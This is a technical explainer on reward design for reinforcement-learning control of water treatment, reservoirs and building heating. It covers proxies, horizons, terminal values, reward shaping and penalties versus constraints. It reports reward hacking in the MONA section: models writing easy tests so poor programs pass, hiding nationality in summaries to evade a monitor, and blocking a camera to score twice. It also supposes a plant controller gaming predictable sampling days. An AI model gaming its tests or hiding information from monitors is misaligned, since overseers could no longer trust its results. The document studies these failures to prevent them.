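The relationship between a proxy and the outcome can change once a controller optimises the proxy. Under the existing rules, an oxygen reading of 1 milligram per litre might be a brief dip on a well-aerated day, and the ammonia would stay low. If the reward treats 1 milligram per litre as good enough, a controller that is also rewarded for saving energy will hold the oxygen there all day. When the morning's sewage arrives, the water may leave the tank before the microbes have converted its ammonia. The old data contained no such days, so engineers could not have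 found the problem by checking how oxygen correlated with ammonia.

Engineers can check whether the proxy still tracks the outcome by plotting each laboratory result against the proxy reading from the same time. If the same proxy readings come with worse laboratory results after the AI takes over, the proxy has stopped tracking the outcome. This test needs outcome data that the controller does not directly control. Abitbol and colleagues, for example, found that treatment plants under AI control spent more time in the recommended range of redox potential, a voltage that indicates how much oxygen is available for chemical reactions. But the controller can use redox readings to set the aeration, so they are weaker evidence of good treatment than the manual ammonium samples.

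A dirty sensor causes a different failure. If a fouled oxygen probe reads too low, the controller adds air and wastes electricity, which shows on the bill. If it reads too high, the controller cuts the air and appears to be saving energy until someone tests the ammonia. Either error makes the reading jump when staff clean the probe, so recording the values just before and after each cleaning shows how large the error had become and roughly how much of the apparent saving it caused.

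A proxy can also make it impossible to tell a correct decision from a harmful one. Adam White, Martha White and colleagues at the University of Alberta have worked with the drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. The plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together, before filtering the water through a membrane. In *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2022) let an RL controller set the coagulant dose on a small pilot plant there, with a reward based on sensor readings. In five runs, the controller learned to reduce the dose to zero.

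Liu considers zero the best dose in winter, when the river runs clear under the ice, but a controller that had only learned to save chemicals would also have chosen zero. Alberta Innovates, the provincial agency that funded a pilot project at the plant, says the wrong dose can clog the filters, which are expensive to clean and replace. A reward based only on the next few readings would not account for such slow damage.

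### Rewarding a prediction of the outcome

Designers can reward a learned estimate of the late result instead of a proxy. In aeration, this might mean penalising the ammonia level that a model predicts three hours ahead. The controller then gets an immediate reward based on the predicted value of the quantity that matters.

Better predictions also allow smaller safety margins. Abitbol and colleagues describe the operator's choice of air with a simple model:

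chance of supplying enough air = (ψ − p) / (φ + ψ)

Here ψ is the cost of each unit of air shortfall, φ is the cost of each unit of excess, and p is the price of electricity per unit of air. Too little air risks breaking the law, so ψ is much larger than the other two. If ψ is 40 and φ and p are both 1, the operator should supply enough air about 95 percent of the time.

Suppose the required air is normally distributed around a forecast of 100 units with a standard deviation of 20. To fall short only one time in twenty, the operator has to supply 133 units. A forecast with half the standard deviation needs only 116, which saves 12 percent of the air at the same risk. But if the model is overconfident and the standard deviation is still 20, supplying 116 units leaves the microbes short of air about one time in five. The electricity saving is the same in both cases, so the overconfidence shows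 only when someone compares the forecasts with what happened, or when the ammonia samples come back.

In *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023), the Drayton Valley team studied how to learn such predictions. The team used second-by-second readings from 185 sensors to predict a sum of one sensor's future readings, discounted like the rewards in a return. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the prediction extends about 100 steps ahead.

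The learning method, temporal-difference learning, updates each prediction after one step instead of waiting 100 steps to find out whether it was right. It adds the new reading to γ times its new prediction, compares the total with its old prediction, and adjusts the neural network slightly to reduce the difference. This works well for membrane pressure, which is measured every second. It helps much less with a laboratory result that arrives every ten days, because most steps have no new reading to learn from.

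Janjua and colleagues also tested whether the predictor should keep learning after training. A frozen version trained on four days of data did well when tested on the fifth. They then trained and tuned the predictor on November data and replayed the first week of December as though it were live. The predictions of membrane pressure and incoming water temperature started far from the correct values, and only the version that kept learning corrected the error.

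If a sensor gradually fouls, a predictor that keeps learning will learn to predict the sensor's wrong readings, and its measured accuracy will stay high. Only an independent measurement, such as a laboratory sample, would show that both the sensor and the prediction were wrong.

These predictions also covered less time than the plant takes to respond. In the December test, they extended about 17 minutes ahead. When Liu raised the coagulant dose on the pilot plant, the organic carbon in the filtered water began to change after about 30 minutes and levelled off after about three hours. A controller acting every three minutes, as in one of Liu's experiments, would make about 60 decisions before the full effect of the first was visible.

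Using a prediction to control a plant is harder than making one. Janjua and colleagues predicted what would happen if the plant kept running as usual, but a controller changes how the plant runs, and a model trained on the old data can be wrong about the effects of those changes. If operators add more coagulant when the river is muddy, high doses in the records coincide with dirty water, and a model could learn that coagulant makes the water dirtier. This error may stay hidden while operators choose the dose and appear only when the controller starts to reduce it.

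*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used over two years of recordings from the same plant to build models that generate artificial sensor data. The purpose was to choose learning settings without experimenting on the plant. Neural-network models tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps. Models that joined similar moments from the recordings produced realistic membrane pressure for 30,000 steps, though they were less accurate for other sensors. The learning program in this study still only made predictions and took no actions.

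A spin-off company, RL Core, has put controllers into service at Drayton Valley. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reports that the software adjusts the chemicals and how often the filters are washed, within ranges that operators set. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports reductions of 13 percent in chemical use and 15 percent in the water wasted by washing filters, but doesn't give the measurement period or the method of comparison. Big West Country, a local news site, reports a 75 percent cut in chemicals. The two chemical figures may refer to different chemicals or periods, and neither is a reliable estimate of the controller's effect.

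### Waiting for the outcome

Waiting for the measured result avoids the risk that a proxy or prediction is wrong, but it provides very little data. A treatment works that tests its effluent every ten days gets about 36 results a year. A controller that changes its setpoints every minute, as at Rennes, takes 14,400 actions between results. If a sample is bad, the learning algorithm has almost no way to identify which actions caused it, and the polluted water has already left the works. The usual sign of this problem is a reward that varies with the weather and barely changes with the controller's behaviour.

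A predictable sampling schedule can create another problem. Staff at the French works did not choose sampling days at random. That did no obvious harm there, but if the samples determined a controller's reward, the controller could learn to aerate more on the usual sampling day and less on other days to save electricity. Unannounced samples at varying times would prevent this.

Late outcomes are more useful for judging an overall operating strategy than for rewarding single actions. One example is membrane permeability, a measure of how easily water passes through a filter, which changes too slowly for a short-term reward to capture. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* reports that permeability rose by 25 percent in the ten months after a controller began adjusting how the plant washes its filters. However, water at 15 °C flows through a membrane about 50 percent more easily than water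 at 1 °C. Unless the company corrected for temperature, a ten-month comparison that began in winter could show an improvement of this size without any change in the membrane.

Testing two control settings in parallel largely removes the effect of the season. *Emissions, Energy, and Performance* describes a planned trial with two full-scale aeration basins, one running at low oxygen and the other as a control. Each has its own settling tank and outflow, so engineers can compare energy use, water quality and nitrous oxide under the same weather. Few treatment plants can spare a basin for this, and the microbes in each basin still need months to adapt.

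The French works use their late measurements, manual ammonium and nitrate samples, only to check the results of a controller that acts on fast sensors and forecasts. If staff go too long without sampling, the AI can lose permission to control the blowers until the tests resume.

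## Setting the time horizon and valuing what is left at its end

Even with an accurate reward, a controller makes bad decisions if its time horizon ends before the consequences of its actions occur. Designers therefore have to choose how long the horizon is and how to value the plant's condition at the end of it. The more accurately they can estimate that value, the shorter the horizon can be.

### Matching the horizon to the plant

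*Laxity-Aware Scalable Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Control* (2023) uses a room model whose time constant is the room's thermal resistance multiplied by its heat capacity. If these are 5 °C per kilowatt and 0.4 kilowatt-hours per °C, the time constant is two hours. In such a room, if a controller permanently cuts the heating by 1 kilowatt, the temperature eventually falls by 5 °C, but most of the drop comes after the first hour.

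| Time since the cut | Energy saved | Temperature drop | Share of the eventual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.08 kWh | 0.2 °C | 4% |
| 15 minutes | 0.25 kWh | 0.6 °C | 12% |
| 1 hour | 1 kWh | 2.0 °C | 39% |
| 6 hours | 6 kWh | 4.8 °C | 95% |

The full power saving starts in the first minute. A controller that counted only the next five minutes would weigh that saving against just 4 percent of the temperature drop. If its objective ignored errors below 0.5 °C, it would assign no penalty to the cut.

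A horizon of three time constants captures 95 percent of the effect, which means six hours in this room and about 27 hours in the houses that Dierking and colleagues modelled. This is only a starting point, because the right horizon also depends on prices and equipment. A controller will preheat to save money only if its horizon includes the expensive hours, so a daily price pattern calls for a horizon of about a day. One comparison of heat-pump controllers used a 24-hour window. A shorter horizon is enough for a plant that recovers quickly from mistakes. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues used a horizon of only 15 minutes, in a plant where water flow settles within about five minutes.

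When a controller plans with a model, engineers can lengthen the planning window until the first action stops changing. *Optimal Operation of a Building with Electricity-Heat Networks and Seasonal Storage* (2024) describes a stricter version, the minimum prediction horizon, which is a window long enough to guarantee that the actions about to be carried out match those from solving the complete problem.

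### Converting a discount factor to hours

An RL controller usually has no window. Its horizon comes from the discount factor γ. The weights on successive rewards, 1, γ, γ² and so on, add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the effective horizon is

horizon = step length / (1 − γ).

The hotel controller's γ of 0.98 with five-minute steps gives a horizon of 50 steps, or about four hours. A γ of 0.99 with fifteen-minute steps gives 100 steps, or 25 hours. A reward at the horizon has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and later rewards still count, but for less.

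γ applies at each step, so changing the step length also changes the horizon. Moving the hotel controller to fifteen-minute steps without adjusting γ would stretch its horizon from about 4 hours to 12.5. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which studies an experimental engine that responds far faster than any building, avoids this by first setting the horizon in physical time to match the engine's slow recovery, then calculating γ from it.

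Discounting can also distort costs within a single day. With the hotel's settings, a $100 cost 24 hours away is 288 steps ahead and counts as about 30 cents now. A controller minimising discounted cost would therefore accept the $100 cost tomorrow to save 31 cents now. Money hardly loses value overnight, so this γ makes learning easier but represents the hotel's objective poorly. A fixed 24-hour window would count the $100 in full, but would ignore it completely if it fell an hour later, so the controller can lower its counted costs by delaying expenses until just after the window ends.

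### Why a season is hard to learn

The microbes in a treatment works can take about 90 days to stabilise, and the discount factor a controller needs to cover that period depends heavily on how often it acts.

| Decision interval | Steps in 90 days | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 25,920 | 0.99996 |
| 1 hour | 2,160 | 0.9995 |
| 1 day | 90 | 0.989 |

With a discount factor of 0.99996, the learning algorithm has to find the effect of one action among those of 26,000 others. The returns also become much noisier. If each five-minute reward varied randomly and independently, the 90-day return would have about 23 times the standard deviation of the hotel controller's return, so estimating it with the same precision would take about 500 times as many samples.

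Longer steps help, but *Data-driven control of micro-climate in buildings* (2020) notes that long intervals between decisions make control less accurate, while short ones can badly affect learning. For example, a blower adjusted only once a day could not respond to the morning rise in sewage flow.

Designers can avoid this by using a slow calculation to value the plant's condition and a fast controller that uses those values. *A Moment and Sum-of-Squares Extension of Dual Dynamic Programming* (2018) does this for a borehole that stores heat in the ground between seasons. It divides the year into 12 monthly stages and calculates a function for each that gives the future cost of running the system from any borehole temperature. A controller planning a single stage can then account for the rest of the year without simulating it.

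### Learning from whole outcomes or from predictions

A learning algorithm can run a policy to the end of the period and add up the rewards that followed. This total doesn't rely on predictions, but it is available only at the end and combines the effects of every action. Temporal-difference learning, which the Drayton Valley team used for its sensor predictions, avoids the wait and makes better use of scarce data, but errors in its predictions spread to the estimates for earlier steps. In its simplest form, it is also slow to carry information back through many steps. With daily steps, the penalty for a water shortage on 1 August may need about 120 passes through the data before it affects the estimate for 1 April. Many algorithms combine the two methods by adding up several real rewards and using a prediction for the rest.

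Scoring policies on whole outcomes is practical when the simulator is fast. Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies*, scored each candidate policy for the dam at Lake Como in Italy on a complete 20-year simulation. The search compared only the final scores, so there was no need to identify which day's release had caused a flood. But each run of the search tried 2 million policies, or 40 million simulated years, so this approach can't learn on the lake itself.

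### Actions and measurements that arrive late

Some plants take a while to start responding, because water has to travel down a pipe or a machine has to start. Suppose heat takes 15 minutes to reach a room after the controller orders it, and the controller makes a decision every five minutes. The room is 1 °C too cold, so the controller orders enough heat to warm it by 1 °C. The temperature reading has not changed at the next two decisions, so the controller orders the same amount each time. By the time the first heat arrives, the controller has ordered enough to warm the room by 3 °C.

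The temperature alone does not fully describe the state of this plant, because it omits the heat already on its way. The standard remedy for a known delay is to add the recent commands to the state, which here means the last three. The controller can then learn that a cold room with heat on the way needs no more heating. The drawback is a larger state. For a controller with 12 commands, as in the chiller trials, a three-step delay adds 36 numbers.

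Late measurements need similar treatment. For a laboratory result, the state should contain the last reading, its age and the actions since staff took the sample. If the delay varies, as it does when water moves through a treatment works faster after rain, the state should also include whatever determines the delay, such as the flow. For very long delays, running averages of past actions can replace the full list of them.

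The best policy can be simple even when there is a delay between decision and implementation. *Optimality of Threshold Policies for Heat Storage Optimization* (2026) studies a simplified heat store with such a delay and with random supply and demand. The best policy for this store has a lower and an upper threshold, similar to the rules shops use for restocking.

### Water left at the end of the horizon

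Suppose a reservoir holds ten units of water. Each unit earns 30 if released now, or 50 if released after the controller's horizon ends. If the objective assigns no value to water left at that point, the controller releases all ten units now and earns 300, when waiting would have earned 500.

A terminal value corrects this by adding the worth of whatever remains:

objective = earnings within the horizon + value of the water left at the end.

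If each remaining unit is valued at 50, the controller keeps all ten. In this example, any value above 30 would have the same effect, so a rough estimate is enough.

Each extra unit kept is usually worth less than the one before, because the turbines can pass only so much water in the most expensive hours and a nearly full reservoir may have to spill. Suppose the first unit kept is worth 50, the second 47, the third 44 and so on. The seventh is worth 32 and the eighth only 29, so the controller should keep seven and release three.

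| Units kept | Earned now | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 7 | 90 | 287 | 377 |
| 10 | 0 | 365 | 365 |

A controller that valued every unit at 50 would keep all ten and lose 12. Hydropower planners call the worth of one extra unit the water value. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) defines it as the estimated net revenue the reservoir can earn from that unit in the future.

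Optimal plans also tend to run down heat stores. In the industrial system modelled in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for the Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024), the calculated plan lowers the store to its required final temperature about four hours before the horizon ends. This is optimal for the problem as written, but a factory that keeps operating the next morning may need the heat.

Replanning every hour does not necessarily remove the problem. In *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019), the upper of two reservoirs takes 156 hours to empty at full flow. A controller with a 24-hour window and no terminal value could not empty it within one plan, so it would release at full flow whenever the price was positive. Repeated plans would drain the reservoir in under a week. The study avoids this with a simple terminal value, the energy in the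 stored water times the average price over the period. Water in the upper reservoir is worth more because it can generate power again at the lower one.

Operators can instead require a certain water level at the end of each day. A required level is easy to check and protects the reserve even if the water value is wrong, but it is rigid. If the price in the ten-unit example jumped to 80, a fixed target would force the controller to hold back water that a controller using water values would sell.

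A target also needs something to enforce it. *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kwon and Kim, 2026) simulates a 100-megawatt plant with an end-of-day storage target. The plant pumps water uphill when power is cheap. One part of its controller commits to hourly quantities a day ahead, and another trades every five minutes and can undo the storage plan. A controller can weigh penalties for breaking the plant's limits against trading revenue, so Park and colleagues restricted the available actions and added a fail-safe controller to restore the storage level. Over 48 test days, their design earned $3,313 a day more than an equivalent version that relied on penalties.

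### How accurate the terminal value has to be

If the value assigned to stored water is too high, the controller holds back too much water and may later have to spill it, and if the value is too low, the reservoir runs short. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning*, attribute the critically low storage at California's Shasta Dam in 2021 partly to undervaluing stored water earlier in the year.

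Chen and colleagues calculated water values for two reservoirs that Portland General Electric runs in Oregon. The reservoirs can fill or empty within a month, and planners typically look 8 to 16 weeks ahead. Chen and colleagues planned four weeks at a time and valued the remaining water by the electricity it could generate in later weeks. An extra million cubic metres in the larger reservoir was worth about 417 megawatt-hours in January and 442 in July, when less water flows in to replace it.

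Looking further ahead helped only slightly. In a simulation of 2018, the year's generation plus the value of the water left in December came to 1,330.0 gigawatt-hours with a four-week look-ahead and 1,333.9 with twelve weeks, a gain of 0.3 percent. In February, however, the twelve-week plan generated less than the four-week plan. Its look-ahead extended into May, which was dry, and this raised the water value by 25 percent over the four-week figure, so the plan held water back. That may still have been sensible, since the twelve-week version had the best total for the year.

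In the simulation, the method also generated 9.2 percent more electricity than the company did in 2018. This probably overstates the method's advantage, because real operators also have to follow grid instructions and meet other constraints that the model leaves out.

### Reinforcement learning at Lake Como

At Lake Como, the dam's operators store water in spring for summer irrigation, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood the town of Como. Zanutto and colleagues gave their policies three objectives:

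- **Flooding:** the average number of days a year with the lake above 1.1 metres on its gauge.
- **Water supply:** the average daily shortfall for farms and hydropower plants downstream, which is squared between 1 April and 10 October.
- **Low water:** the average number of days a year with the lake below −0.2 metres, which harms navigation, tourism and wildlife.

Squaring the summer shortfall penalises one large shortfall more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Ten days that are each short by 10 cubic metres a second give a total penalty of 10 × 10² = 1,000, while one day short by 100 gives 10,000. A policy can therefore reduce its total penalty by rationing water early. Zanutto and colleagues chose the exponent to imitate the preferences of the lake's operator.

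Each policy set the daily release from the date, the lake level and a forecast of inflow, and the search also chose which forecast to use and how many days of it. The search produced a set of policies that balanced the objectives differently. Zanutto and colleagues judged the set by its hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible outcomes the policies match or beat. The hypervolume was 18 percent higher than for policies without forecasts and 6 percent higher than for an earlier method that selected the forecast first, but these percentages are not reductions in floods or shortages.

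The search consistently selected a three-day local forecast over forecasts reaching weeks or months ahead. When Zanutto and colleagues supplied perfect forecasts, it selected a horizon of 20 to 25 days. The useful horizon therefore depends on how accurately inflow can be predicted, as well as on the size of the lake. With an accurate short forecast, the policies kept the lake higher before summer because they could lower it in time when a flood was coming.

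The gains may be smaller in practice. Zanutto and colleagues optimised and scored the policies on the same years, 1999 to 2018. They also had to generate artificial three-day forecasts for the years before 2014, when the real ones began.

In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) built a simpler test from the same lake's records. They trained a standard RL algorithm on 52 years of data and tested it on 13 other years. With daily steps and a γ of 0.995, the controller's horizon was about 200 days, long enough to connect spring storage with late-summer demand. The reward penalised unmet demand, overflow, very low water and releases beyond what users needed. The controller scored better than four simple rules, the most sensible of which followed a moving average of past demand. They did not compare it with the lake operators' actual releases, so the result is only weak evidence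 about whether it would improve on them.

This reward has no term for the water left at the end of each one-year run. That probably does little harm, because the controller gets no reward for releasing more than users need. If it were rewarded for generating electricity, the same omission could lead it to drain the lake every December.

Both studies had to weigh floods against shortages. *Tree-based fitted Q-iteration* (Pianosi, Castelletti and Restelli, 2013) presents a method that learns policies for every weighting of the objectives in one training process. The people responsible can then compare the results before deciding how many flood days to accept for a better water supply.

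### Intermediate rewards

When the real reward comes late, designers often add smaller rewards for apparent progress, a practice called reward shaping. A reservoir controller might receive a bonus for storing water, so that it gets feedback on that choice right away instead of in August.

Such a bonus can reward the controller for losing money. Suppose electricity costs 30 per megawatt-hour all day, and a pumped-storage plant recovers 75 percent of the energy it uses. Using one megawatt-hour to pump water up and then releasing it loses 7.50. If the designer adds a bonus of 10 each time the water goes up, the round trip adds 2.50 to the controller's score, so the controller will pump water up and release it all day at a loss to the plant's owner.

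Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as 10 for each unit of stored water. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The controller now gains when the level rises and loses when it falls. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

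[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The terms between the first and last states cancel. If the controller runs indefinitely, the term for the final state shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy starting from s₀ therefore gets the same total bonus, so the bonus does not change which policy is best. Pumping water up and down earns no net bonus, and the loss of 7.50 counts in full.

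Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward not derived from a potential may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such rewards. Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the added reward does not change which policy is best, so it preserves any mistake in the original reward.

With a fixed horizon, the final term remains. In the three-step example, this term is γ³Φ(s₃), a terminal value that can change which plan is best. A designer should set the final potential to zero if the only goal is to speed up learning, but keep it and make it as accurate as possible if the goal is to stop the controller from draining the reservoir.

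If the potential equalled the true future value of every state, a controller could choose correctly by looking one step ahead, because the potential would already account for everything after that. The question is then whether those values should come from recorded outcomes or from people.

### Long plans and human approval

A longer horizon also makes it easier for a controller to form plans that people cannot understand. For example, if the controller at a treatment works timed its aeration to suit the sampling days, each change in airflow would look ordinary on its own.

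Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, call this kind of behaviour multi-step reward hacking, meaning an unwanted strategy that earns a high reward only through several steps together. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action on

score = immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The rewards that actually follow do not enter the score. The system can still learn a long plan, but only from steps that the overseer expected to help, and it has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off later.

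Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings:

- **Programming:** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL learned to write correct but very easy tests, which made poor programs score well. MONA earned less measured reward but produced programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan decisions:** A model summarised each application and then decided from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary RL learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA did not, and scored about as well as possible without that information.
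- **A grid game:** An agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. With a one-step horizon plus approval, it pushed in a single box as intended.

The method reduces performance somewhat, because a system trained this way will not learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. It also does not prevent tricks that work in a single step, such as closing a cooling valve to collect an energy bonus. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for future systems whose behaviour people may be unable to check. They do not recommend it for current systems, for which they consider better monitoring sufficient.

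The approval must also be based on a prediction, not on observed results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a fixed copy of the model completed the loan decision, the hidden use of nationality returned. By the same reasoning, a water value is close to an approval if planners set it by judgement, but not if it is learned from the earnings of past releases.

None of the tests involved a physical plant, and slow plants would make the overseer's job difficult. To judge a change in aeration, the overseer would have to predict what the microbes will do over the following weeks, which engineers often cannot do well. In the grid game, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all when approval was noisier.

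Farquhar and colleagues describe an intermediate version that counts rewards over a fixed number of steps and adds the overseer's approval at the end. For the room with a two-hour time constant, a six-hour window would include nearly all the effects of an action and leave little for the overseer to judge. In a treatment works, the same window would cover the electricity use and much of the ammonia response, but the engineer would have to judge almost all of the effects on the microbes.

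## Treating comfort and safety limits as penalties or as constraints

The hotel valve controller's score combines comfort and energy use, so with the wrong weights the controller can score higher by shutting a valve and letting a room overheat. Its designers could instead have ruled out temperatures outside a set range, or let the training software adjust the comfort weight until the rooms stayed in range. The three methods sometimes produce identical behaviour, but they offer different guarantees and fail in different ways.

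### Three ways to write a limit

Suppose a room must not fall below 20 °C. The violation, v, is how many degrees the room is below that limit, or zero if it is warm enough. Engineers often add up violations over time in kelvin-hours (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), so a room that is half a degree too cold for two hours accumulates one kelvin-hour.

A fixed penalty charges the controller w for each unit of violation:

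minimise the total of (cost + w × v) over all steps.

This guarantees nothing about how cold the room gets, because the controller will accept any violation that saves more than the charge.

A Lagrangian method replaces w with a weight λ, called the multiplier, which changes during training. The designer chooses a tolerated average violation, d, and after each round of training the software sets

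new λ = λ + η × (average violation − d),

where η is a small step size. The software also keeps λ between zero and a cap. The weight rises while the rooms are colder than the designer tolerates and falls once they do better. If it settles, the average violation over the training conditions will be about d or less, but single hours can be much worse. That may be acceptable for an office. It is no use for chlorine in drinking water, where a day with the right average could include an hour with none.

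A constraint on each action restricts what the controller may choose:

minimise cost, using only actions whose predicted next temperature is at least 20 °C.

This limit applies at every step, but to the predicted temperature, not the actual one. If the model overestimates the temperature by half a degree, the room can end up half a degree too cold. A limit on the command, such as a maximum valve opening, needs no model, so the software can guarantee it.

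### The shadow price

The electrically heated room from the first section shows when a penalty and a constraint lead to the same behaviour. Keeping the room one degree warmer takes an extra 0.2 kilowatts, which costs 3 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is the temperature limit's shadow price, the extra cost per degree of tightening it slightly.

If each kelvin-hour below 20 °C saves 3 cents of heating and the penalty is 4 cents, the controller loses a cent by letting the building get colder, so it holds 20 °C just as it would under a constraint. Raising the penalty to 40 cents doesn't change its behavior. If the penalty is 2 cents, the controller gains a cent per kelvin-hour. The saving and the penalty both grow in proportion to the shortfall, so the tenth degree below 20 °C is as profitable as the first, and the controller turns the heating off.

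Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013) state the general theorem in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*. In a convex problem (roughly, one without separate local optima) that meets some technical conditions, a linear penalty with a weight above the largest shadow price gives the same solution as the constraint, if the constraint can be met. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact, and its use in MPC goes back at least to *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000).

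Engineers usually don't know the largest shadow price in advance, so they find the weight by tuning, as Jerez and colleagues point out. The shadow price also changes. If electricity rises to 30 cents, or if someone leaves a window open and the room loses heat twice as fast, the shadow price becomes 6 cents. The 4-cent penalty that had worked then leads the controller to switch the heating off.

With a quadratic penalty, w × v², the violation shrinks gradually as the weight grows but never reaches zero, because the penalty for a very small violation is less than the saving. If the saving is 3 cents per degree each hour, total cost is lowest at a violation of 3/(2w) degrees, which is half a degree when w is 3 and a twentieth of a degree when w is 30.

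### Penalties and constraints in unfamiliar buildings

A competition that opened in 2026 has provided a good test of how much the choice matters. Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, describe its task, which is to write one controller for simulated commercial buildings that it has never seen. The score for each five-minute step is

score = 0.6 × comfort loss + 0.2 × energy cost + 0.2 × carbon emissions,

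and lower is better. The comfort loss grows in proportion to the temperature error up to 5 °C outside the comfort range, then quadratically. Unlike the hotel's comfort term, it has no ceiling, and it counts each zone by its occupancy.

A controller does not have to treat comfort as a penalty, even though the score does. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) built two MPC controllers that differed only in how they handled comfort. One could choose only actions that its model predicted would keep every zone in range. If there were none, it minimised the violation first and the cost second. The other added a linear penalty to the cost, with a weight in watts per degree for each zone.

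Both ran for 30 simulated days in each of 30 training scenarios (six buildings in each of five climates), and then on 48 new buildings from the same generator. All figures are in thousandths of a point per step.

| Controller | Training: total | Comfort part | Energy and carbon | Unseen: total | Comfort part | Energy and carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
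| Penalty, 100,000 | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Penalty, 10,000 | 8.48 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 11.49 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| Penalty, 3,000 | 9.14 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 52.97 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
| Penalty, 1,000 | 142.2 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 630.9 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

The highest weight gives the same result as the constraint, as the theorem predicts. At a weight of 1,000, the controller does almost nothing to maintain comfort. Some comfort loss remains even with the constraint, and more in the unseen buildings, because the model's predictions are imperfect and some zones cannot reach their comfort range in time.

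The table also gives the shadow price in the units of the score. Lowering the weight from 10,000 to 3,000 on the training buildings raises the comfort part from 0.16 to 1.04. That part already includes the factor of 0.6, so the comfort loss itself rises by 0.88 / 0.6 = 1.47. Energy and carbon fall by 8.32 − 8.10 = 0.22. Each unit of lost comfort therefore saves

0.22 / 1.47 ≈ 0.15.

The competition's penalty for that unit is 0.6, about four times the saving, so a controller that gives up comfort loses points. The figure is averaged over all the training buildings and over a wide gap between two weights, so it is only a rough guide to any single building.

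A penalty outperforms a constraint when the comfort weight is below 0.15. Chen and colleagues checked this by rescoring the same runs with smaller comfort weights, where a lower score is better. At a weight of 0.06, the constraint scores 0.02 for comfort and 8.34 for the rest, a total of 8.36. The penalty of 3,000 scores 0.10 and 8.10, a total of 8.20, which is 1.8 percent better. At 0.006, a hundredth of the real weight, the penalty of 1,000 is 28 percent better, because comfort then matters so little that a constraint would waste energy on it.

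The best penalty weight on the training buildings was 10,000, which beat the constraint by 0.2 percent there but did 3.9 percent worse than the constraint on the unseen buildings. Only six of the 48 buildings did more than 1 percent worse, and the average loss was 11.6 percent in Phoenix but zero in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. Chen and colleagues attribute this to shadow prices that vary with the building and the climate.

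The controller planned only one five-minute step ahead, which may have made the problem worse. In its model, warming a zone by one degree in that time takes heating power roughly equal to the zone's heat capacity divided by 300 seconds. A zone that stores 3,000 kilojoules per degree needs about 10 kilowatts, so a penalty weight of 10,000 watts per degree barely offsets the heating power, and the controller leaves a larger zone cold. Much of that heat would still be warming the zone half an hour later, but a one-step plan doesn't include that benefit. A longer horizon would probably have lowered the weight needed to match the constraint.

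Perfectly tuning the penalty weight improved the score by only 0.2 percent, whereas a weight of 3,000 made it 7.5 percent worse on the training buildings and almost five times as bad on unseen ones. An engineer who has to guess the weight should therefore guess high. The comparison used only one simulator, and fixed rules handled slower matters such as night-time temperatures and morning warm-up.

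### Three learned policies over 29 simulated years

The exact-penalty theorem describes the best solution, which a learning algorithm may never find. Chen and colleagues also trained three RL policies to set the airflow and heating in each zone, using a common algorithm, proximal policy optimization. The first policy had a fixed penalty, which was the competition's score, and the second had a Lagrangian multiplier. The third had a projection layer, which replaces any action that the model predicts will break the comfort range with the nearest one that it predicts will not.

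The next table gives the total loss on four scenarios not used in training, with the comfort part in brackets, again in thousandths. The first three rows are averages of three training runs, and the last two rows are averages of two runs.

| Simulated experience | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 17 months | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
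| 4 years | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
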